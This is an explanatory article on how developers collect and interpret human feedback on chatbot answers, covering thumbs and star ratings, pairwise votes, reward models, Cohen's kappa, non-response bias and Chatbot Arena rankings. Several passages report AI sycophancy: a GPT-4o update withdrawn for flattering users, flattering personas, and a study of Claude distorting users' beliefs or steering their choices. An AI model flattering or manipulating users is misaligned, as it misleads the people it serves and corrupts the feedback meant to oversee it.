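# Ratings, pairwise choices and behavioural signals as human feedback on AI outputs: reliability, incentives and noise

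## The three kinds of feedback and what each one measures

Developers collect three kinds of human feedback on an AI system's answers. An explicit rating is a deliberate judgement of one answer, such as a thumbs up or down, a number of stars or a score from 1 to 7. A pairwise choice is a deliberate judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A behavioural trace is something a person does for their own purposes that a developer later interprets as a judgement, such as copying the answer, editing it, asking for another, complaining or leaving. Developers use all three to decide which version of a model to release and to train the next one, so misreading the feedback can lead to a recurring fault in the product.

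### One answer, three questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a quick pasta dinner, gets a recipe for carbonara and presses the thumbs-down button underneath. The press shows that the recipe fell far enough short of what the person hoped for that they stopped to press a button, which doesn't necessarily mean the recipe is bad. The developer can't see what the person was comparing it with, which could be their grandmother's carbonara or what the same chatbot suggested last week. Most people press nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Users had to press and hold a message to leave a heart, and a missing heart could mean boredom, quiet satisfaction or not knowing that the option existed.

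In a pairwise choice, the chatbot shows two recipes side by side and asks which one the person prefers. The person can compare them directly instead of guessing at a standard, but the choice doesn't record how good either recipe is. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user complained of having to choose between two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and at other times between two that were both wrong. Whichever answer the user picked, OpenAI received it as the better one. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) records an earlier version of the question from May 2023, in which ChatGPT users who regenerated an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same.

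In the third case, the person ignores every button and types "it should be vegan". The carbonara recipe answered the question as asked, although in the log this reply looks like a complaint about it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes nearly the same exchange from real conversations and notes that such a follow-up is about one user's wishes. A model used to sort the complaints extracted for the paper judged only 47.9% to hold for everyone who might ask the same thing. The user was trying to get a suitable recipe, and the verdict on the first answer is the developer's inference.

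### Users and paid raters

Users have their own purpose and are normally unpaid, while paid raters judge answers, usually under written guidelines. Who gives the feedback is separate from what form it takes. For example, Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, covers both thumbs and side-by-side votes from users, while Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid workers as they read.

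Paid raters give developers control over feedback, because a developer can tell them what to look for, require them to read to the end and deliberately give them difficult cases. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, whom they had screened for skill at spotting harmful text and for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result matched the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. Han and colleagues similarly argue that guidelines encode what researchers think users want. Raters also can't observe how well an answer serves the user. They can check that the steps in the carbonara recipe make sense, but only the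 user finds out whether the dish turns out well.

Developers can't rely on user feedback alone, because users rarely give it and sometimes reward responses the developer considers unacceptable. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, and the model that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at praise in logs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and found that many of the prompts behind it were attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, describes feedback after release as potentially cheap, scalable and representative. Such feedback is representative only if the people who respond resemble those who don't.

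Raters may also work from real users' prompts. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. This is consistent with OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which states that the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. A rater who works from such a log sees a real question, but one that someone else asked.

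### From judgements to a changed model

The simplest use of feedback is to compare versions. A developer can show raters answers from an old and a new model and count the wins. Ouyang and colleagues did this, and their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On a live product, developers usually run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns among the results it compares, so these tests draw on all three kinds of feedback. Even a fair, randomised comparison can use the wrong measure. Test users liked the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew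 within days because it flattered people.

Monitoring can work with less representative data. If thumbs-down reports on recipes double overnight, somebody should read those conversations. It hardly matters if the people who press the button differ from other users, as long as they differ in the same way as they did the day before.

Training asks the most. The method that most chatbots inherited took shape at OpenAI in 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to shorten Reddit posts. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries and released 64,832 of the comparisons. With these they trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the summary. Then they let a second model write summaries, had the reward model score each one, and adjusted the writer so that high-scoring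 summaries became more likely. (This last step is reinforcement learning.)

The reward model stands in for human judges because people are slow. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI reports that the last step of training went through a million summaries, far more than its roughly 80 contractors could have judged. This means the summarising model is trained to score well on a prediction of human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, partly to keep the summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen. The method worked well. A model of 1.3 billion parameters beat the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries did so 43% of the time.

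InstructGPT applied the method to general instructions in 2022. Paid trainers ranked answers for ChatGPT's reward model, but when OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November, it also asked the public to report bad answers through the interface and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the most useful reports. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI then trained reward models for GPT-4 on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, combined with further labelled comparisons. By 2025 Meta was training a reward model on its users' heart reactions.

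### Four words for what can go wrong

Reliability is how consistently the same answers would get the same verdicts if the same person or someone else judged them again. In the summary project, two researchers looking at the same pair picked the same winner 73% of the time, even though the researchers had written the criteria themselves. A developer who demands 95% agreement from contractors on a task like this is asking for more than the researchers could achieve.

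Validity is how closely the verdict matches what the developer wants to know. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the finished models reflected this mismatch. The raters may have been consistent, but they were measuring something other than the quality the researchers cared about.

Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next and averages out with more data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model it with a rater who sometimes reads both answers and sometimes flips a coin. Say 80% of careful readers would prefer answer A, and raters read carefully 70% of the time. Then A gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the votes. With enough votes A will still come out ahead, but more votes won't correct its margin, which is too small because the coin flips pull A's share towards 50%.

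Bias is error in one direction, and collecting more data from the same raters does not reduce it. The raters in the summary project tended to favour longer summaries, so the model learned to write to the maximum length. After OpenAI corrected for length, raters' preference for its larger model's summaries fell from 70% to 65%. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's early wordiness partly to the same bias in its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

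Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated after a survey of their priorities. The ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey had not mentioned, at least as strongly as with the researchers' text measures of the qualities it had mentioned. Yet people who had asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. For them at least, length was partly a matter of taste, so a developer should count it when measuring what people like, but not when measuring whether answers are correct.

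### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure reliability is to have two people judge the same answers and count how often they agree. The trouble is that people who hand out one verdict nearly all the time will agree often without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two judges would reach if each kept their usual proportion of verdicts but dealt them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two pairs of judges who each rate 100 answers and agree on 80 of them:

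| Each judge's verdicts | Both "good" | Both "bad" | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% good, 50% bad | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 90% good, 10% bad | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | −0.02 / 0.18 = −0.11 |

The second pair of raters never agreed that an answer was bad, so their 80% agreement is useless if the goal was to find bad answers. You can see this from kappa but not from the raw percentage.

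The correction for chance agreement is easier to calculate for pairwise choices. If each judge picks the left-hand answer about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the researchers' 73% agreement on summaries becomes a kappa of about 0.46. Kappa also varies with the set of labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that two of its researchers reached 0.70 when marking whether a user's message contained feedback, 0.74 when sorting messages into praise, complaint and no feedback, and 0.60 when choosing among six labels. Kappa can also fall sharply when the material changes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared an AI judge's rulings on whether a revised answer had fixed a problem with human annotations, and got 0.81 on errors they had planted but 0.24 on complaints from real conversations.

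Careful judges can still produce a low kappa. Liu, Wang and colleagues stress that a preference task typically has no true label, since two attentive people can want different things from a recipe.

### Turning choices into scores

A pile of pairwise choices is hard to use until somebody turns it into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and derives the chance that one beats another from the difference between their scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

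P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%. Public rankings of chatbots usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-ranked model wins 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%, of the votes. An answer that careful readers prefer 80% of the time should lead by about 241 points, but with the coin-flipping raters included it gets 71% of the votes and a lead of about 156.

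Most reward models for chatbots learn from pairwise choices through the same formula. For each pair, training raises the score of the answer that people preferred and lowers the score of the other. The change is largest when the model had scored the rejected answer much higher than the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs from each prompt by having raters rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

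The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is a convention (Stiennon and colleagues set theirs at the average human-written summary), and a high score can belong to the best of several bad options, which was the forum user's complaint. Because each option gets a single score, the model also treats all raters as one group. If half of them love the carbonara and hate the vegan version while the other half feel the reverse, the two recipes get equal scores, just as they would if every rater were indifferent.

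## Collecting explicit ratings: who answers, when they answer and how standards drift

Anyone who adds ratings to an AI product has to decide which rating buttons to offer, how many qualities to ask about, when to ask and whom to ask. These choices can change the ratings more than a real improvement in the answers would.

### A thumb, stars or a scale

The main advantage of a thumbs up/down rating is that it takes one tap, and users don't have to work out what separates a 3 from a 4. But it only shows whether an answer met a person's own standard. If a new model turns every decent carbonara recipe into an excellent one, the people who pressed thumbs up before will press it again, and the approval rate won't change.

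Stars and longer scales can pick up that kind of improvement as long as people leave some room at the top of the scale, but often they don't. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI writing aid for people who offer mental health support online. Participants rated the aid's replies about 4.8 out of 5 for both readability and safety, so even a much better version could gain only about 0.2 of a point on either.

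One person's 3 may also be another's 4. A developer with dozens of ratings from the same person can subtract that person's average before comparing answers. Paid raters supply that many, but few users do. Adding more points to the scale doesn't obviously help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that human and AI raters agreed best on the shortest. That matters to a developer who plans to have a model do some of the rating later. The human raters also agreed well with one another on the longer scales, so the result doesn't show that people are more consistent on a short one.

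A thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating is usually better than a scale on a live product, where users have little reason to interrupt what they're doing. A scale suits paid raters, who have time to learn what its points mean.

### One overall score or several qualities

An overall rating lets people decide for themselves how much each quality matters. Someone in a hurry may forgive a dull recipe because it takes only ten minutes, and the developer doesn't have to guess how to weigh speed against dullness. But the developer can't tell from a low score alone what to fix.

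The *PeerPen* participants rated 17 replies that the aid had drafted and 54 of their own that it had revised. Drafts and revisions scored about the same on readability and safety. They clearly differed only on "actionability", or whether the reply offered something to do. Drafts averaged 3.82 on this and revisions 4.24. In an average over five qualities, that gap of 0.42 would shrink to 0.08, and a developer would probably miss it. With only 17 drafts, though, the gap is little more than a hint about where to look.

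*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment on a planning aid for people who write with a chatbot. Paid raters scored 107 of the resulting business briefs on seven qualities from 1 to 4, with a written description for every point. To earn a 4 on feasibility, a brief needed a realistic path with key steps, a timeline or pilot, and a way to measure success. Briefs written with the aid scored 0.44 of a point higher on average across the seven qualities, but the difference was 1.20 on feasibility and only 0.03 on quality of argument. The aid had mainly helped people plan, which readers could not have learned from the average alone.

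The scores for individual qualities are less dependable than the total, however. An AI judge's scores for all 594 briefs were also higher with the aid, but the clearest gains were in argument, evidence and impact. Testing more qualities also raises the chance of a false positive. If two versions are identical and a developer runs seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant.

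It is reasonable to ask someone to fill in seven scales if they are earning £25 an hour, as the Microsoft raters were. But a user who has just received a recipe will put up with one question, and perhaps an optional list of reasons after a thumbs down.

### At once or later

The best reason to ask people for ratings straight away is that they still remember the answer. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task. Each participant used one of them and marked, scene by scene, whether it had helped. One group found its assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, the other in 83.8%. Afterwards both groups filled in a ten-item questionnaire, and their answers clearly differed on only one item, whether the assistant had told them what they needed to know. This was partly because the questionnaire also covered other things, such as frustration. Even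 so, a developer with only the questionnaire results could easily have concluded that the assistants were interchangeable.

Ratings also vary with timing. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users rated the chatbot's answers 4.36 on average during the first five turns of a conversation and 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. Answers that arrived within ten seconds averaged 4.25, and those that took more than thirty averaged 3.98. Conversations may run long because the problem is hard, so the decline over turns doesn't prove that people tire of the coach. But a developer who collects ratings for one version early in conversations and for another late will be comparing the timing as well as the versions.

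### What people can't know yet

Someone who rates a chatbot's carbonara recipe right after reading it can judge whether it looks clear, quick and suited to what's in the fridge. But they haven't cooked it or seen the recipe that a different version of the chatbot would have given them.

Kewenig and colleagues measured this in the Microsoft experiment. They asked 297 people to write two briefs each with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For their first brief, 153 participants had extra panels that made them specify their message, reader and goal, and then choose a structure, before the chatbot drafted anything. The other 144 used the same chatbot without the panels. Nobody had panels for the second brief.

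The AI judge scored first briefs written with the panels 0.09 points higher on the four-point scale (0.29 standard deviations), a small but real gain, and the human raters saw a larger one. Yet the people who had used the panels rated the AI as less helpful than the others did (4.40 versus 4.77 out of 5).

They had reasons for this. With the panels, the first brief took 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4, and people reported more mental effort. They noticed the extra time and effort as they wrote, but could have seen the benefit only by comparing their brief with one they'd have written without the panels. Some of the benefit came after the rating. On the second brief, former panel users still scored 0.07 of a point higher and gave the chatbot clearer instructions. Three days later, 64.6% of the former panel users who answered a follow-up survey could recall the topic of their first brief, compared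 with 45.6% of the other group.

A product team that kept whichever version users found more helpful would have dropped the panels. That would have been a mistake only if a slightly better brief is worth eleven minutes, which the helpfulness rating doesn't show. The result is also tentative, because the researchers didn't publish their analysis plan in advance and the AI judge agreed only moderately with the human raters about individual briefs, although both found that the panels helped.

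People can take a bad consequence into account only once they've noticed it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 563,612 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or down for signs that Claude had distorted people's beliefs or steered their choices. Thumbs up were more common than average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Someone who is pleased with an answer and doesn't know it's false has no reason to press thumbs down. Thumbs up were much rarer where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and that didn't sound like them. The low ratings in that group are partly a result of the method, since the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases.

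Likes can also be a poor guide to outcomes in gentler settings. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an AI gave people prompts during gratitude writing exercises. Participants who liked more of the prompts reported a better writing experience, but likes were not significantly associated with short-term changes in well-being.

Asking later would catch more of this, but many people won't come back. Kewenig and colleagues offered 20 prizes of about £30 for completing the three-day survey and still lost about half of their participants. Outcomes can also be too noisy to show a difference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after feedback from one of four AI personas, some objective and some flattering. Those with the objective persona added 14.65 words on average and those with a mildly flattering one added 6.69, but the quality of the final drafts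 didn't detectably differ. A workable compromise is to collect immediate ratings widely and ask a small random group again once they've had time to use the answer, which for the recipe means asking the next day how dinner went.

### Everyone or a random sample

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer and leave rating optional. This gives anyone with a serious complaint a way to make it, but few people use the buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google between March and May 2025. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The figure is 2% when counted by conversation, so a response rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Meta's rate for heart reactions is lower still, at 0.1%. Most users seem to know about the buttons, since 400 of the 526 chatbot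 users in a survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu had pressed one at some point.

To see what this silence can do to an approval rate, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 90% are good. Satisfied users press thumbs up 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users press thumbs down 3% of the time. Then suppose the dissatisfied become a little less willing to complain, and press only 2% of the time:

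| | Dissatisfied press 3% of the time | Dissatisfied press 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 900,000 (90%) | 900,000 (90%) |
| Thumbs up | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Thumbs down | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 69% |
| Response rate | 0.75% | 0.65% |

The product is the same in both columns. The gap between these approval rates and the true 90% is non-response bias. It arises because the people who press differ from those who don't. With 7,500 ratings, the usual margin of error around the 60% is about one percentage point either way, but the true figure is 30 points higher.

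The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

observed odds of a thumbs up = true odds of a good answer × (press rate of the satisfied / press rate of the dissatisfied)

Here the true odds are 9 to 1, and satisfied and dissatisfied users press 0.5% and 3% of the time, so the observed odds are 9 × 1/6 = 1.5 to 1, or 60% approval. A real decline in quality can also leave the approval rate unchanged. If good answers fall from 90% to 85.7% while the press rate among dissatisfied users falls from 3% to 2%, approval stays at 60%.

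If press rates stay the same, approval rates can still show which version is better, but they can misstate the size of the difference. A new version with 92% good answers would get 66% approval, so the developer would correctly see an improvement but would think it was 6 points instead of 2. An A/B test makes such comparisons more reliable, unless the new version changes who presses, for instance by being so friendly that satisfied users press more often.

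In real data, we don't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users press the rating buttons, so the formula mostly shows how widely the share of satisfying answers could vary. In the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, 79.8% were thumbs up. That would mean 96% of all answers satisfied people if dissatisfied users were six times as likely to rate as satisfied users, but 66% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate. The monthly share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, which could reflect better models, different users or different rating habits. Sharma and colleagues warn that the people who rate are a self-selected group.

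### Correcting for the people who don't answer

The most direct remedy is to pick answers at random and ask users to rate them. Suppose the developer asks about 20,000 of the million answers, and 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users respond. That gives 5,400 positive ratings and 800 negative ones, or 87% approval, which is close to the true 90%. Users still choose whether to respond, so the improvement comes mostly from the response rates being closer in relative terms, since 40% is only a third higher than 30%, while 3% is six times 0.5%. A random sample also lets the developer ask each user only rarely.

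Researchers who recruit people and ask them for feedback can get it for most conversations. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, from 11 people who tried an AI tool for analysing genetic data. However, these 11 recruits may not resemble the tool's eventual users.

Reports should give the response rate next to every approval rate, because it limits how wrong the approval rate can be. If a share *r* of the people in a sample respond and a share *p* of those respondents approve, the true share of satisfied people in the sample lies between *r* × *p* (if everyone who did not respond was unhappy) and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) (if they were all happy). With 86.5% responding and 90% of them approving, the range is 78% to 91%. In the example with 20,000 prompts, it is 27% to 96%. For volunteered thumbs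 with a 0.75% response rate, it is below 1% to above 99%. The extremes are unlikely, but readers should know that ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who did not respond.

Reweighting corrects for differences that the developer can see. Suppose everyday questions make up 70% of a chatbot's traffic and coding 30%, but coders rate more often, so everyday questions receive only 40% of ratings. If approval is 80% for everyday questions and 50% for coding, the raw average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. Weighted by actual traffic, it is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. This corrects for the excess of coders, but not for unhappy coders rating more often than happy ones, because the log doesn't record whether the coders who didn't rate were happy.

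A small random sample can help fill that gap. In the running example, prompted users approve at odds of 6.75 to 1 and volunteers at 1.5 to 1, so the developer can multiply the volunteers' odds by 4.5 to make the two comparable. The developer needs to check this factor regularly, because it would be wrong if people became more or less willing to complain.

Kewenig and colleagues also checked whether missing follow-up answers could have skewed their results. The two groups had returned at nearly the same rate (49.1% and 49.7%). They also looked for other differences between people who returned and people who didn't, and repeated the analysis with statistical estimates in place of the missing answers. The advantage in recall shrank but remained. They acknowledge that such checks cover only measured differences.

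When correction isn't possible, a developer can at least limit the claim. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI helped produce feedback on students' work. It found no evidence that students rated the AI-assisted feedback as less useful, but states that this result applies to the feedback students rated, not to every student's experience.

### When people's standards rise

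Approval can fall for a product that hasn't changed because people come to expect more, even when a developer asks a well-drawn sample the same question with the same timing. Scores can also drift upwards, for example where people feel awkward about leaving a bad one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) measured how fast expectations had risen on Chatbot Arena, where visitors who like neither answer can vote that both are bad.

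The analysis used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that the vendor had promised not to alter or models with fixed, published weights. It compared each pair of models only with itself at other times, so better models joining the site couldn't directly affect the result. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

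Although people rejected both answers more often over time, their choices between the models barely changed. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share had dipped in 2023, but the dip was based on few votes and a small set of early models.

Several other things could have produced the same rise, and Chen and colleagues tested them by narrowing the data:

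| Rival explanation | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Easy, single-message English prompts only | 1.30 points |
| Companies quietly altered how the models ran | Only models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 points |
| The website changed | Votes within the same period between page changes | 1.03 points |
| Harsher people joined | The same voter at different times | 1.90 points |

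The rise appears in every test, but it is noticeably smaller in some, so prompts or page changes may account for part of it. People who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They hadn't learned their standards by voting on the Arena, so they presumably brought them from using AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next, so they weren't simply reacting to the last thing they saw.

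Meanwhile the models on the site improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, because users' expectations had risen too.

The study has limits that affect how its numbers can be reused. Its data end in August 2024, and models have changed so much since then that the current rate of drift could be higher or lower. Arena visitors are people who enjoy comparing AI models. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and it contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. They also couldn't tell whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws. Voting that two answers are both bad isn't quite the same as pressing thumbs down on one, although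 both depend on the rater's own idea of what is good enough.

The remedy is to keep some frozen models in the evaluation and measure the drift on them. Suppose people reject a chatbot's answers 17% of the time in January and 25% in June, while rejections of the frozen reference models go from 16% to 23%. Drift then accounts for seven of the chatbot's eight points, leaving one to be explained by changes in the product. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

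Whether to subtract the drift depends on the decision. A developer checking whether last month's release broke something needs the corrected figure, but the uncorrected figure is the right measure of whether customers are satisfied today, because a customer who now expects more really is less satisfied. Each rating in a training set should also carry its date, since people may now reject an answer they accepted in 2023.

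## Collecting pairwise choices: blind votes, agreement with experts and fragile rankings

People's rising standards have little effect on a choice between two answers, because a person holds both to the same standard. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) built a website around such choices for a similar reason. They couldn't get tens of thousands of strangers to follow one marking scheme, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

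The site opened in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. It is now a company, and was renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The company also ranks models that make images and video or search the web. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported that all its services together had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by mid-2026.

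### From a prompt to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for A, B, a tie or both bad. The site hides the models' names until the vote so that their reputations can't influence it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count, and the site draws two new models after each vote. Answers can still reveal who made the model by naming it, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned a model or a company.

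Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows the site to show new and leading models more often than others, and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. The most frequent pairings would otherwise dominate the scores, so the software gives each of their votes less weight. If model A is paired with B three times as often as with C, a vote on A and B counts a third as much as a vote on A and C.

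The software then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely under the Bradley–Terry formula. Counting wins would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. A tie counts as half a win for each side. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied this procedure for a smaller site and counted "both are bad" as a tie, so two excellent answers and two terrible ones can have the same effect on the ranking.

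On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. The formula implies that it should win 51% of the votes between the two.

A lead that small could easily be luck. Suppose a new model collects 1,000 votes that pick a winner, all against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known. The 95% margin of error on its score is then about 22 points either way, and it would take roughly 9,500 votes to bring that down to seven. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval for each score and, since November 2025, a "rank spread". Arena finds a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own, and adding one. For the worst possible rank, it counts every other model whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval, and again adds one. With invented margins, the top three might look like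 this:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,527 ± 6 | 1,521 to 1,533 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,520 ± 5 | 1,515 to 1,525 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,512 ± 4 | 1,508 to 1,516 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied under that rule because either could be second, even though A's whole interval lies above C's. Someone choosing between A and C should compare the intervals instead.

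### Longer and tidier answers

Arena's voters, like the raters in OpenAI's summary project, tend to prefer longer answers, and they also favour formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, describes how to adjust the scores for this. The idea is to give length a score of its own, as if it were another contestant:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

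Here *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the software estimates *g* and the models' scores together from the votes. LMSYS calculates the length difference as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then rescales it so that one unit is a typical difference. Because of the division by total length, a 20-word gap counts for much more between short answers (0.33 for 40 words against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500). LMSYS adjusts for headings, lists and bold text in the same way.

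Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. With that coefficient, if two models are otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of the time, which is equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

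The adjusted score estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length and format. This can differ from which model has the better content, because useful detail also adds length. If a carbonara recipe is longer because it explains how to keep the eggs from scrambling, the adjustment may remove some of the credit it deserves for that explanation. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials to solve it.

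In *RSI Arena*, the main result depended on the adjustment. Ten AI agents had each trained a chatbot from the same unfinished NVIDIA model, and visitors compared the results with one another and with NVIDIA's own finished version. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's version led the best of the ten by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the adjustment, but only by 1,095 to 1,094 after it. The coefficient for lists was 0.294, nearly ten times Arena's, while the one for length was too uncertain to rule out zero. Developers should therefore estimate these effects from their own votes, and they need more than the 795 votes used in this analysis to get precise estimates.

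Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings is even better, because preferring longer answers is partly a matter of taste.

### Do voters agree with experts?

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues compared voters' choices with those of experts on random samples of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues considered high.

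But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, whoever judged them. Its share was 76% to 81% among voters and 83% to 89% among experts, so much of the agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa can be estimated from the published win rates by treating each verdict as a win for one side:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
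| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These kappas are rough, because each row covers at most 160 battles and ties would change the figures. Even so, they make the study much weaker evidence of the voters' reliability than the raw percentages suggest. Even the experts' agreement barely exceeded chance on the GPT-3.5 battles, so the samples were a poor test of either group. Battles between closely matched models would have been a better test, and the ranking also depends most on voters' judgement in those battles.

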